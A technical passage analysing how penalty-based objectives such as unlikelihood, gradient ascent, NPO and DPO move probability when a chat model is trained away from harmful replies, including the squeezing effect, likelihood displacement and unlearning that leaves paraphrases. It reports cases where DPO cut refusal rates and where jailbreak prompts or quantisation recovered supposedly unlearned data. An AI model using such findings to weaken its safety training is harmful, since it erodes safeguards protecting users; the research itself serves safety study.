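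Mu and colleagues apply unlikelihood to probable completions, where it pushes hard. They generated solutions to mathematics problems, kept wrong ones, and chose the 50,000 that the model found most probable. Even so, the penalty added little in their comparison. It lowered the average score over six benchmarks from 26.2% to 25.6% for the smaller of their two main models, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and from 38.8% to 37.0% for the 7-billion-parameter model. When the models had many attempts per problem, the penalty raised the smaller model's score slightly, from 69.0% to 69.4%, but still lowered the larger model's. They kept the coefficient on the penalty small, giving 10^−4 as an example, to prevent the supposed explosion. A better reason for a small coefficient is that the loss penalises nearly every token of a long solution, including the correct steps.

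### Raising a safe token instead

A developer can also make "Sure" less likely without any penalty, by training on a refusal. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity or Precision?*, describe ordinary training as giving no explicit signal about the wrong tokens. It pushes them down only because the probabilities have to add up to one. For a safe token s, ordinary training changes the logits by η(e_s − p), and the log-probability of a harmful token h changes by

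Δ log p_h = −η(p_h + p_s − Σ_j p_j²)

With "I" as the safe token, the bracket is 0.0008 + 0.880 − 0.788, or about 0.092. One unit step of ordinary training on the refusal therefore lowers the log-probability of "Sure" about 64 times as much as one unit step of unlikelihood on "Sure". A unit step of gradient ascent on "Sure" lowers it about 19 times as much as the refusal step does.

The effect on "Sure" depends on which refusal is used. If the stored refusal opens with "Sorry", the bracket is 0.0008 + 0.119 − 0.788, which is negative, so "Sure" becomes more likely. A full unit step raises its probability from 8 to about 12 in 10,000. Training on "Sorry" takes probability mainly from "I", so "Sure" gains relative to "I". This increase reverses once "Sorry" is likely enough, and in a real model the shared parameters may mask it. A developer who wants the harmful opening to become less likely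 from the first update should train on refusals the model already prefers.

Ordinary training on the preferred refusal also loses its gradient as p_s approaches 1, because Σ_j p_j² approaches 1 too and the bracket goes to zero. Wang and colleagues criticize ordinary fine-tuning in general because its gradient becomes negligible on tokens the model already predicts confidently. If the safe token holds all the probability except the harmful token's share, then p_s = 1 − p_h, and the ordinary loss −log p_s equals −log(1 − p_h), the unlikelihood loss on the harmful token. The gradients of both methods therefore vanish together as p_h approaches 0.

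Welleck and colleagues use a combined loss that trains on the correct next token and adds α times the unlikelihood penalty on a wrong one. If the wrong token has probability p, the gradient on its logit is p(1 + α), where ordinary training contributes p and the penalty contributes αp. Setting α = 1 therefore doubles the gradient from ordinary training, which has very little effect when that gradient is only 10^−4.

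DPO gives its chosen and rejected responses the same weight, β(1 − a), and some developers add ordinary training on the chosen response to strengthen the push on it. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) shows that with the common settings of β = 0.1 and a coefficient of 1 on the added term, that term pushes on the chosen response at least ten times as hard as DPO does. The ratio is twenty at the start of training, when DPO's weight is 0.05, and it grows as that weight falls. Cho, Oh and colleagues warn that the added term can then dominate training and move the model far from the reference.

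If a chat model already opens with "I" almost every time, ordinary training on refusals will barely lower the probability of the harmful opening any further, and neither will unlikelihood training. Lowering it much further requires an objective whose weight doesn't shrink with the token's probability, such as gradient ascent, NPO or DPO, but these objectives keep squeezing the other tokens.

### Whether the rejected gradient explodes or vanishes

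Several papers on DPO report that the gradient on the rejected response explodes as that response becomes unlikely, while the table above shows its weight slowly falling. Both results follow from the DPO loss, because the papers take the derivative with respect to the response's probability and the table uses the derivative with respect to its log-probability.

*3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2024) differentiates the DPO loss with respect to the rejected response's probability, p. With the chosen response's probability held fixed, this derivative grows in proportion to p^(β−1) as p approaches zero, so it goes to infinity whenever β is below 1. But training changes probabilities through logits, and a small change in a rare token's logit changes its probability by only about p times as much. The gradient with respect to the logit is therefore proportional to p × p^(β−1) = p^β, which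 goes to zero.

Take a one-token rejected response that had a probability of 0.01 under the reference model and has since fallen a million-fold, to 10^−8, with β = 0.1 and the chosen response fixed:

| Size of the derivative of the DPO loss | At p = 0.01 | At p = 10^−8 |
|---|---|---|
| With respect to the probability | 5 | 2,000,000 |
| With respect to the token's logit | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Yan and colleagues support their argument with a small artificial experiment, in which a three-layer network chose among ten responses to four prompts. During DPO training, the probabilities of the rejected responses dropped drastically, and the derivative with respect to those probabilities rose sharply. A constant push on the logits is enough to produce both results. It lowers the log-probability by the same amount at every step, so the probability shrinks exponentially and any derivative with respect to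 it necessarily grows.

Other papers derive the explosion from the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. *InfoPO* (Xiao, Ge and colleagues, 2025) writes the rejected part of the DPO gradient as ∇π/π, where π is the rejected response's probability, and says that the norm of this term becomes extremely large as π approaches zero. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (Houliston, Pace and colleagues, 2024) likewise concludes that dividing by π strengthens updates on responses that are already unlikely, and Cho and colleagues say that 1/π causes unbounded updates.

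But the numerator also contains π. By the standard identity ∇π = π∇log π, which Wu and colleagues use in their analysis of ordinary training, π cancels and ∇π/π equals ∇log π. For a whole response, this gradient is the sum over its tokens of e_y − p, backpropagated through the network. Each token's e_y − p vector has a length of at most √2. The gradient can be large if the response is long or the network's logits are sensitive to its parameters, but a low probability alone can't make it grow without limit.

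These papers describe a real imbalance. For a rejected token with a probability near zero, the vector e_y − p has a length between 1 and 1.41. For a chosen token that the model already predicts with a probability of 0.99, the length is at most 0.014. DPO multiplies both vectors by the same weight, so the rejected token's push on the logits is about a hundred times as strong. This happens because the chosen token's gradient has shrunk, while the rejected token's has hardly changed. Clipping the overall gradient norm, a common remedy for exploding gradients, would scale both down together and leave the imbalance unchanged. Houliston and colleagues are also right that nothing in DPO stops it from pushing an unlikely rejected response further down.

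Cho and colleagues replace the rejected response's probability in the loss with a mixture of its current and reference probabilities, which keeps the derivative with respect to the probability finite. Xiao and colleagues combine ordinary training on the chosen response with a penalty equal to r. The push weight w equals r for this penalty, and the mixture's weight also shrinks in proportion to r once r is small. Both methods therefore make the push on the logits fade much faster than DPO's. They don't prevent an explosion in the logits, because DPO's push is already bounded. The fading depends on how far the response's probability has fallen from its reference value, so a rare response still gets a full push at the start.

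Xiao and colleagues say that their gradient on the rejected response is smaller than DPO's, but at β = 0.1 this is true only after the response's probability has fallen about 24-fold. At the start of training, their weight is 1 and DPO's is 0.05. When they trained Mistral-7B, an open model, the chosen responses lost less probability than under DPO. A penalty that fades quickly could explain this, but so could the other half of their loss, equally well, because it trains on the chosen response with a weight of 1, where DPO's weight starts at 0.05.

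On a long harmful reply, such a penalty can fade almost immediately, because a 200-token reply becomes 24 times less likely when each token's log-probability falls by only 0.016 nats.

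## Predicting where the removed probability goes: the squeezing effect

A penalty on a rare token also changes the probability of every other token. In the four-token example, one gradient ascent step of size 1 against "Sure" has this effect:

| First token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "I" | 0.880 | 0.940 |
| "Sorry" | 0.119 | 0.059 |
| "Sure" | 0.0008 | 0.00013 |
| "Step" | 0.0003 | 0.00013 |

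The probability of "Sure" falls by less than 0.001, but the probability of "I" rises by 0.06, almost all of it from "Sorry". "Step" loses more than half of its probability, although the training didn't penalise it. If "Step" opens a list of instructions, the training has also made a second harmful opening rarer.

Later in a reply, the token that gains probability may continue a harmful answer, so it helps to know before training which token that will be.

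### Two guarantees and several trends

Ren and Sutherland analyse a simplified model. A fixed network turns the prompt into a list of numbers, its features, and training changes only the final layer, which turns the features into logits. One gradient ascent step against token y then changes the logits by

Δz = −s(e_y − p)

where s is the learning rate multiplied by the squared length of the feature list. This is the shared update from the previous section, which lowers the penalised logit and raises the others. For other penalties, s also includes the push weight.

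They prove that, at any step size, the penalised token becomes less likely and the most likely of the other tokens becomes more likely.

The proof compares logit changes in pairs. After the update, token i has its old probability divided by

A_i = Σ_j p_j exp(Δz_j − Δz_i)

which is a weighted average with one factor for each token j. A factor is above 1 if j's logit rose relative to i's, and below 1 if it fell relative to i's.

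Every other logit rose relative to the penalised token's, so for that token the average is above 1 and its probability falls. The most likely of the other tokens gains probability. The logits of these other tokens rose in proportion to their probabilities, so none rose by more than this token's, and the penalised token's logit fell. The penalised token's factor is therefore below 1 and no factor is above 1, which puts the average below 1.

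The more likely of two unpenalised tokens always gets the larger increase, so their order never changes. If the developer repeats the step, the same token gets the larger increase each time.

Ren and Sutherland's other predictions are trends rather than guarantees. They expect likely tokens to gain probability and unlikely ones to lose it, and they expect the effect to be stronger when the distribution is peaked or the penalised token is rare. They also list as a guarantee that the lost probability goes "largely" to the most likely token, but their proof only shows that this token gains some probability. They themselves show that when all tokens are equally likely, the lost probability spreads evenly over the other tokens.

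A small classifier with 50 labels and five random features, trained with a step size of 0.5, illustrates these cases. When every label had a probability of about 0.02, penalising one raised the others evenly. The weights were then set to make labels 5 to 11 likely. Penalising label 11, the most likely, moved its probability to labels 6, 9 and 10 and left the rest almost unchanged. Penalising label 42, which had a probability of about 10^−5, sharply raised the probability of label 11 and lowered that of every other label, including 6, 9 and 10.

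The squeezing effect was more obvious with 1,000 labels. Ren and Sutherland conclude that it should matter in language models, whose vocabularies often have more than 50,000 tokens. But they also suggest that a larger effective learning rate may have caused the difference. That explanation is more likely, because the number of labels has no separate effect in the formula below.

### Which tokens gain

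For a small step, the change in the log-probability of an unpenalised token i is

Δ log p_i ≈ s(p_i + p_y − Σ_j p_j²)

This is the previous section's formula for training on a safe token, with the sign reversed. Token i gains only if

p_i + p_y > Σ_j p_j²

The right-hand side is the average probability of a token sampled from the model at that position. When the penalised token is rare, p_y has little effect, and only tokens with probabilities above this average can gain probability.

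A token that fails the test loses probability at any step size because, by Jensen's inequality, the exact change in log p_i is never greater than the small-step estimate. A token that narrowly passes can still lose probability if the step is large.

Ren and Sutherland argue that when the distribution is "very peaky", all tokens except the most likely one lose probability. The test shows more exactly that this happens once the top token holds more than half of the probability, if the penalised token is rare enough. Language models are often in this position. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Policy Optimization*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model, the correct solutions to 1,000 mathematics problems, one token at a time. The model's most likely next token matched the solution 84% of the time. If the model's probabilities are roughly accurate, its top token has an average probability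 of about 0.84 on such text.

By contrast, when the penalised token is the most likely one, its probability is at least Σ_j p_j², so every other token passes the test and gains probability.

The table shows one gradient ascent step of size 1 on a distribution over four tokens, for three choices of penalised token. Here Σ_j p_j² is 0.46.

| Token | Before | Penalise D | Penalise B | Penalise A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
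| A | 0.600 | 0.680 | 0.808 | 0.438 |
| B | 0.300 | 0.252 | 0.110 | 0.441 |
| C | 0.0999 | 0.069 | 0.082 | 0.120 |
| D | 0.0001 | 0.00002 | 0.00007 | 0.00011 |

Penalising D raises A's probability by 0.080, about 1,000 times the 0.00008 that D loses. Nearly all of A's gain comes from B and C. When the developer penalises B instead, A gains 0.208, and 91% of that comes from B.

Ren and Sutherland expect the most likely token to gain more when the penalised token is rarer. These numbers go against that part of the trend, since A gains less from a penalty on D than from one on B. But the source of the gain is worse when the target is rare, because the probability comes from tokens that nobody wanted to change.

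Now suppose these four tokens could come next partway through a harmful answer. A continues the answer, B turns to a refusal, and D is an unusual word from the stored reply. Penalising D lowers the chance of turning to a refusal from 0.30 to 0.25 and raises the chance of continuing from 0.60 to 0.68. The training loss improves because D has become less likely.

A developer can run this test before training. One pass over the prompt and the stored reply gives the full distribution at every position, which is enough to compute Σ_j p_j² and identify the tokens that can gain probability. Squeezing starts where the probability of the reply's tokens dips, at the harmful opening and at any odd choices of wording. In the earlier 100-token reply, each token after "Sure" has a probability of one half. Σ_j p_j² cannot be more than one half at such a position, so every alternative passes the test or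 ties. Squeezing begins there too if training continues until those tokens are also rare.

### Why normalisation alone does not squeeze

It is tempting to attribute the squeeze to the fact that probabilities have to add up to one. But suppose that an update lowers only the penalised token's logit, by an amount δ, and leaves the other logits alone. Every other token j then has the probability

p_j′ = p_j / (1 − p_y(1 − e^−δ))

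The divisor is below 1 and is the same for every j, so the probabilities of all the other tokens grow by the same factor and stay in the same proportions to one another. In the table's example, lowering D's logit by 1 multiplies the probabilities of A, B and C by about 1.00006, so the refusal token gains slightly.

The squeeze comes from the changes to the other logits. The log-probability of D is its logit minus the logarithm of Σ_j exp(z_j), and gradient ascent lowers it by both reducing D's logit and increasing that sum. The sum is most sensitive to the logits of likely tokens, so these rise most. In the example, A's logit rises by 0.6, B's by 0.3 and C's by 0.1. The sum grows by about 61%, and only A's exponential grows by more than that, so only A's probability rises.

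*SPS* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies squeezing in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems and offers a proof that it follows from the softmax, but the proof leaves this step out. It lowers one token's logit and holds the others fixed. It correctly derives the formula above, in slightly different notation, but then concludes that the other tokens all become less likely. This is a sign error, since dividing by a number below 1 makes a probability larger. The paper repeats the argument for whole sequences, with the same error.

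Huo and colleagues explain the effect in words by saying that the update increases the softmax denominator, which does happen for a rare token under a real gradient step. Their conclusion that probability concentrates on the most likely token also agrees with the theorem. But the algebra in their appendix doesn't support that conclusion, and a developer who relied on the algebra would expect squeezing from an update that doesn't cause any.

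*Anchored Policy Optimization* gives the correct logit update but draws too mild a conclusion from it. Wang and colleagues say that the probability taken from a wrong token goes to the other tokens in proportion to the probability they already have. That would raise every other token's probability by the same factor, as in the formula above, but the update actually raises each token's logit in proportion to its probability. They infer that a correct but unlikely token recovers by a negligible amount when training penalises an error, whereas such a token usually loses probability. For example, when the developer penalises D, token C's logit rises but its probability falls by 31%.

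### The same cost under every penalty

A developer might hope to avoid the squeeze by choosing a gentler objective. At a single position, this doesn't work. Dividing the change in log p_i by the fall in log p_y gives

(p_i + p_y − Σ_j p_j²) / (1 − 2p_y + Σ_j p_j²)

The push weight and the learning rate are both part of s, which cancels. To first order, one nat of suppression therefore has the same side effects under gradient ascent, unlikelihood, NPO and the rejected term of DPO. In the table's example, lowering D's log-probability by one nat lowers B's by about 0.11 nats and C's by about 0.25, and raises A's by about 0.10.

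The result also holds over many small updates. The direction of each step depends only on the current probabilities, so all these objectives move the distribution along the same path at different speeds. If the developer trains until D is a hundred times rarer, at one in a million, B falls from 0.30 to about 0.09 and A rises from 0.60 to almost 0.9. Unlikelihood reaches the same probabilities but takes far longer.

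The same path is less worrying at the harmful opening. Reducing the probability of "Sure" from 8 in 10,000 to one in a million also lowers "Sorry" from 12% to about 0.6%, and nearly all of that lost probability goes to "I". The model still refuses, but its refusals begin in less varied ways.

A developer who raises the coefficient on the unlikelihood loss until it suppresses rare tokens gets the same squeezing, because the coefficient only changes how fast the model moves in the same direction. Reducing the squeezing requires an update in a different direction, such as one that also raises the probability of a refusal token.

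This equality holds for a single position, but a stored reply has many. Unlikelihood puts most of its weight on tokens to which the model already assigns high probability, where there is little or no squeezing, while gradient ascent applies full weight to the reply's improbable opening. Two runs can lower the log-probability of the whole reply by the same amount and still produce very different squeezing, because they lower different tokens.

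### Measurements on small language models

Ren and Sutherland looked for the effect in DPO training of six small open models: four Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and two Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 and 1.8 billion. They drew 5,000 training examples from each of two public preference datasets, Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback. The chosen and rejected responses came with the data, so training was off-policy.

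They then picked 500 training prompts as probes and tracked the log-probability of many kinds of response to each. These included the chosen and rejected responses, ChatGPT rewordings of both, answers to other questions, unrelated English sentences and shuffled words.

Almost all of these became less likely during DPO. The rejected response fell faster than its rewordings, which fell faster than rewordings of the chosen response. The chosen response rose at first in some runs and then fell. Ordinary fine-tuning at a similar learning rate produced much slower declines.

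These falls alone don't show where the probability went. A response with a log-probability of −130 has almost no probability to lose, so asking where it went only makes sense for individual tokens. Ren and Sutherland therefore took the model's most likely next token at each position in the chosen response, given the text so far, and added up the log-probabilities of these tokens. Over eight epochs (passes through the training data) of DPO, the total rose from −113 to −63. For comparison, ordinary fine-tuning raised the log-probability of the chosen response itself only from −130 to −90.

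If the average response had 100 tokens, a rise of 50 nats would take the top token's typical probability from about 0.32 to 0.53. This increase agrees with the theorem's prediction that the top token gains probability while most others lose it.

The measurement has some weaknesses. Each top token is predicted from the preceding text of the chosen response, so together the top tokens don't form a reply that the model would write. DPO's chosen term also acts directly at these positions, while the penalty acts along the rejected response, so some of the rise could come from positions where the chosen token was already the most likely. Ren and Sutherland also tried to track the total probability of all other tokens, but the numbers became too small for the computer to represent, so they had to extrapolate part of the curve.

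In another experiment, Ren and Sutherland gave the model zero, one or ten epochs of ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen responses before DPO, with the same learning rate in both stages. The longer the fine-tuning, the faster the tracked responses fell once DPO began. Ren and Sutherland attribute this to a more peaked distribution and to rejected responses that had become less likely. Both changes should strengthen the squeeze according to the test, but they happened together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. A later section describes a more direct check, which makes the rejected responses more likely before DPO.

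The same top-token measure moved much less in reinforcement learning. Huo and colleagues generated greedy answers to problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and averaged the log-probabilities of the whole answers. Training with GRPO, a method that rewards answers scoring above the average for their group, raised this average from −124.3 to −122.4. GRPO also directly raises the probability of correct answers, which could account for such a small change. The AIME 2025 results are harder to trust because three different training methods have the same value to seven decimal places.

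Ren (2025) repeats the DPO analysis in his doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, and reports consistent trends in models from 410 million to 3 billion parameters. Those models are much smaller than a current chat model. The rejected responses were mostly reasonable answers that people liked less, not rare harmful replies from a model that normally refuses. The theorem gives a reason to expect squeezing in that case too, but these experiments didn't test it.

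### When the prediction can fail

The theorem covers a fixed network with a trainable final layer. In a full model, training also changes the features, and the probabilities of tokens that depend on similar parameters can move together. One of the two guarantees still holds in a weaker form. In any network, a small enough gradient ascent step lowers the log-probability of the penalised text, provided the gradient of that log-probability isn't zero, because the gradient points in the direction that changes it fastest. There is no comparable guarantee for the most likely token, whose probability can fall if its parameters overlap enough with those of the penalised token.

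Even in the simplified model, an update at one position affects others. If a second position has similar features, its logits also move in the direction −(e_y − p), where p is still the distribution at the penalised position. The tokens that tend to gain there are those that were likely at the penalised position, regardless of what the model preferred at the second. Penalising a token deep inside a harmful answer could therefore make that answer's likely continuations more probable in other contexts.

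To apply their analysis to a whole training run, Ren and Sutherland also assume that the relative influence of one example on others stays fairly stable. They checked this directly on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The full calculation required too much computation for language models, so they tracked a lower bound on the influence, along with the direction of the changes.

DPO's chosen response changes the picture as well, because it gets the same push weight as the rejected one. At the first token where the two differ, the text before it is identical, so the total change in the logits is

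s(e_c − p) − s(e_r − p) = s(e_c − e_r)

where c is the chosen token and r the rejected one. The two p terms cancel. The chosen token's logit rises by s, the rejected token's falls by s, and no other logit moves. The remaining tokens keep their proportions to each other, and the chosen token gains relative to all of them, whether or not it was the most likely.

For a refusal that opens with "I" and a harmful reply that opens with "Sure", this cancellation happens at the first token. After that, the two replies have different preceding text, so the terms no longer cancel. Ren and Sutherland expect squeezing to dominate where the two contexts are dissimilar, but their theorem omits the chosen term, and they leave the interaction between the two terms to future work. For DPO, the positions to check for squeezing are therefore those after the first token of the harmful reply.

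The optimiser matters too, because the theorem assumes plain gradient descent. Adam's first step uses little more than the sign of each gradient. In the simplified model, a first step on one example would therefore raise all the other logits by nearly the same amount, except those of tokens so rare that their gradients are negligible. Equal increases don't cause squeezing, because they leave the ratios between those tokens' probabilities unchanged. Later steps also depend on Adam's running averages from other examples, so their effect is hard to predict from theory alone.

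After a few dozen updates, a developer can check the forecast with only one more pass over the same stored replies, which gives the new distribution at every position. If the tokens that passed the test have gained probability and the others have lost it, the simple formula describes the run well enough to plan with. Otherwise, the measured changes are a better guide to where the probability is going.

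## When the probability moves to another harmful answer

Penalizing a stored harmful reply makes a chat model safer only if the probability it loses moves to harmless text. Probability removed at the reply's first token usually moves to a refusal, but further into the reply it can move to another wording of the same harmful answer. The model then produces the stored reply less often but complies with the harmful request as often as before.

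### When a refusal gains

Chat models tend to word their refusals in very few ways. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, gave two open chat models 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless instructions and counted how often each five-word opening occurred in the replies. The most common opening accounted for over 20% of replies to the harmful instructions, but about 1% of replies to the harmless ones. Llama-3-8B-Instruct began half of its replies to harmful instructions with "I cannot provide information".

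On a typical harmful prompt, the first token of the model's most likely refusal is probably far more likely than any other token. Penalizing "Sure" would then squeeze probability toward that refusal, making the model safer and its refusals even more uniform.

This doesn't hold for every prompt. Angell and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B's greedy reply was harmful for 1.6% of their requests. On those prompts, the most likely continuation leads to compliance, so penalizing a rarer harmful wording would tend to make that continuation even more likely. A developer can find these prompts before training by reading the greedy reply to every prompt. Reading only the first token isn't enough, because "I" can begin "I can explain how" as well as "I can't help".

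Training may also make "I cannot" more likely after a harmless question that resembles a dangerous one, such as how to kill a process on a computer, because an update at one position changes the logits at others with similar features. XSTest, a set of prompts that includes harmless requests on sensitive subjects, can test for this.

Formulaic refusals may also weaken with further training. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B, a base model without safety training, on 9,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful instructions. In one version the answers to the harmful instructions were fixed refusal strings, and in another they explained why each request was harmful. The model trained on fixed refusals gave harmful answers to 42% of a separate set of harmful requests, and the one trained on explanations to 35%. After further training on 10,000 harmless instructions, those rates rose to 80%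 and 61%. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues attribute the difference partly to how unlikely the fixed refusals were under the original model. Refusals that gain probability from squeezing are already likely under the chat model, so they may last longer than fixed strings taught to a base model.

### When a paraphrase gains

A stored harmful reply has a rare opening, but after that opening the model would readily write most of the rest. Unlearning researchers face the same situation when they try to remove memorised facts from a model.

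Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model to forget a tenth of the fictitious authors in TOFU. One question asked which language an author usually writes her books in, and the memorised answer was that she "typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience". NPO cut the benchmark's probability score for such an answer from 0.98 to 0.06 and its word-overlap score from 1.00 to 0.20, but the model's new answer was "She mainly writes in English." Gradient ascent reduced both scores to zero on another question, but only because the model repeated the word "always" over and over.

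To test whether the paraphrase was a fluke, Li and colleagues collected many answers from the original model, sorted them by probability and had a judge model compare their meaning with the memorised answers. The most probable answers were also the closest in meaning. They then tracked the log-probability of each group during training. Both gradient ascent and NPO at first made the most probable group more likely while making the memorised answers less likely. Under gradient ascent, the group's probability later collapsed along with the rest of the model's language, but under NPO it stayed high.

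Li and colleagues call this the squeezing effect, after Ren and Sutherland, and attribute it to the softmax. But the effect is strongest when training penalises unlikely outputs, and the memorised answers in TOFU were very likely. Penalising the most likely token lets the probability of every alternative rise, so if the alternatives are other ways to give the same answer, the model can end up producing a paraphrase without the squeezing effect.

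The same problem arises after the opening of a harmful reply. A model that has written "Sure" can begin its next sentence in dozens of ways, nearly all of which continue the harmful answer. Penalizing one of them mainly shifts probability to the others.

Li and colleagues propose to penalise the likely alternatives as well. Their token-level version, BS-T, splits the penalty at each position between the stored token y and the model's k most likely tokens. The logits change by

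Δz = −η((1 − λ)e_y + λq − p)

where λ is the share that goes to the k likely tokens and q is the model's distribution restricted to them. If those tokens hold nearly all of the probability, q is almost equal to p, and the update becomes −η(1 − λ)(e_y − p), which is gradient ascent with a smaller step. At such positions BS-T barely changes where the probability goes, unless the developer flattens q with a temperature setting, which the method allows.

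The sequence-level version, BS-S, samples whole answers in which the model is confident and adds them to the penalised data. This changes the training more, because it also penalises paraphrases that would have gained probability. The table compares both versions with NPO. The TOFU scores, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, combine forgetting with general usefulness, so higher is better. The last two columns give Zephyr-7B's accuracy on WMDP's multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, where chance is 0.25, and on MMLU, a general knowledge test.

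| Method | TOFU, 5% forgotten | TOFU, 10% forgotten | WMDP biology | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| NPO | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| BS-T | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| BS-S | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| Retrained without the facts | 0.62 | 0.65 | – | – |

BS-S comes closest to the retrained model, though NPO was already close when the model had to forget a tenth of the authors. The difference is larger on MMLU, where the model loses far less general knowledge with BS-S than with NPO. Li and colleagues also report that both of their methods lowered the probability of the target and of its likely neighbours throughout training.

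A developer can't apply BS-S unchanged to a chat model that nearly always refuses, because its most confident answers are refusals and the method would add them to the penalised data. The developer could either use a judge to remove the refusals first or sample continuations from just after the harmful opening, where most of the model's confident text is harmful.

### Choosing where the probability goes

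A developer can train the model on a harmless answer instead of penalising each likely paraphrase. In *ReLearn*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) do this for unlearning by rewriting each question in several ways and fine-tuning the model on relevant but vague answers. For example, when asked how fans can contact a certain person, the model learns to reply "through conventional electronic communication channels" instead of giving the address.

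One explanation of why penalties fail is a two-stage process called a probability seesaw. In Llama-2-7b-chat, several next tokens often had substantial probabilities. Suppressing the most likely token moved the second most likely into first place, and that token could still begin the private answer. With further training, its probability fell too, and the probability spread over random tokens. In Gemma-2-2b-it, one token held most of the probability and there was no strong second candidate, so the probability moved almost directly to random tokens.

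This looks like the opposite of squeezing, since the distribution becomes flatter. Pushing down a token flattens the distribution at first if the token was dominant, but sharpens it if the token was already rare. A long harmful reply contains both kinds of token, so one training run can strengthen a refusal at the start of the reply and make the later text incoherent.

On a test of private information, NPO with extra training on the data to be kept scored 0.99 for forgetting, and ReLearn scored 0.88. But the test counts information as forgotten if the reply lacks the key names and details, so a nonsense reply gets a perfect score. GPT-4o rated the fluency of the NPO model's replies to those questions at 1.12 out of 5, and ReLearn's at 4.94. ReLearn also kept more of the knowledge it was supposed to retain, scoring 0.74 against NPO's 0.45.

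The penalties had hidden much of the private information without removing it. When Xu and colleagues also tried a jailbreak prompt on the trained models, the forgetting score fell by 9.1% for NPO and 5.0% for gradient ascent, while ReLearn's rose by 6.9%. Merely storing the model's parameters in a less precise number format cut NPO's score by 18.2%.

Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, draw a similar conclusion from a survey of gradient-based methods. They distinguish a model that stops giving an answer from one whose internal representation of it has weakened, and reserve "true forgetting" for a model equivalent to one retrained without the data. None of the methods they reviewed achieves true forgetting. A developer who wants fewer harmful replies may not need it, since a model can know how to make a poison and still refuse to explain it. But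 if the model gives the same instructions in new words, the training hasn't stopped the harmful replies either.

### When preference training lowers the preferred answer

DPO also specifies where the probability should go, because each pair contains a chosen response. By the formula in the previous section, a DPO step raises the chosen token relative to all others at the first position where the two responses differ. But that formula assumes training changes only the final layer. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) found that in real models the chosen token can lose most of its probability.

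Likelihood displacement is a fall in the probability of chosen responses during successful preference training. It is benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

Their simplest experiment used prompts that state an opinion and ask whether the model agrees, and each answer was a single token. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers, then ran DPO on a single prompt picked at random. The table gives the preferred answer's probability at the start and at its lowest point, averaged over ten such prompts, and lists notable tokens whose probability rose.

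| Model | Chosen over rejected | Chosen token's probability | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes", and another form of "No" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes" and "Yeah", and other forms of "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
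| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No" and "Never", and other forms of "sure" |

In the third pair of rows, Llama's "Yes" lost almost all of its probability, but much of that probability went to the same word with different capitalization or a leading space, so the meaning of the model's answer may not have changed. Training OLMo to prefer "No" to "Never" made it more likely to agree. When the two training answers had similar meanings, answers with the opposite meaning gained probability.

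The explanation lies in how a model computes logits. The network turns the text so far into a list of numbers h, the hidden embedding, and each token t has its own list W_t, the unembedding. The token's logit is the inner product W_t · h. In a full model, a DPO step changes h as well as the unembeddings, and it moves h in the direction W_c − W_r, where c is the chosen token and r the rejected one. The logit of any other token t therefore changes in proportion to

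W_t · (W_c − W_r)

Subtracting the rejected token's unembedding from the chosen token's cancels whatever the two have in common. In an invented example, each unembedding has only two numbers, one for negation and one for emphasis. "No" and "Never" are equally negative, so subtracting "Never" from "No" leaves zero for negation and a negative number for emphasis. The table shows a small step of size 1 in which the change to the unembeddings also raises the logit of "No" by 0.1 and lowers that of "Never" by 0.1.

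| Token | Unembedding | Probability before | Logit change | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (1, 0) | 0.85 | +0.1 | −0.06 |
| Yes | (−1, −0.5) | 0.14 | +0.5 | +0.34 |
| Never | (1, 1) | 0.01 | −1.1 | −1.26 |

"Yes" gains because it is less emphatic than "Never", even though it means the opposite of the chosen answer. The rarity of "Never" also matters. If "Never" had a probability of 0.20 and "No" 0.66, the same logit changes would raise the log-probability of "No" by 0.07, because lowering "Never" would free more probability.

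### How DPO made two models refuse less

Razin and colleagues then tried to make two chat models refuse more often. For each unsafe prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of requests that a model should refuse, they sampled two responses from the model and had a judge label each as a refusal or not. They always preferred a refusal to a non-refusal, and used a reward model to choose between two responses of the same type.

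After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts had fallen from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT, and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It fell similarly on test prompts. The model now complied with some prompts to which it had originally given two refusals.

For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. In those pairs, DPO penalised a refusal that the model had just written. The experiment therefore shows likelihood displacement, but it doesn't show what happens when a developer suppresses a rare harmful answer. When both responses were of the same type, choosing the winner at random gave similar results, so the reward model's preferences among refusals didn't cause them. Training only on pairs of refusals, or only on pairs of non-refusals, also reduced the refusal rate.

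Razin and colleagues predict which pairs will cause displacement with the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. As the model reads a response, it produces one hidden embedding before each token. If H_c is the sum of these for the chosen response and H_r the sum for the rejected one, the score is

CHES = H_c · H_r − |H_c|²

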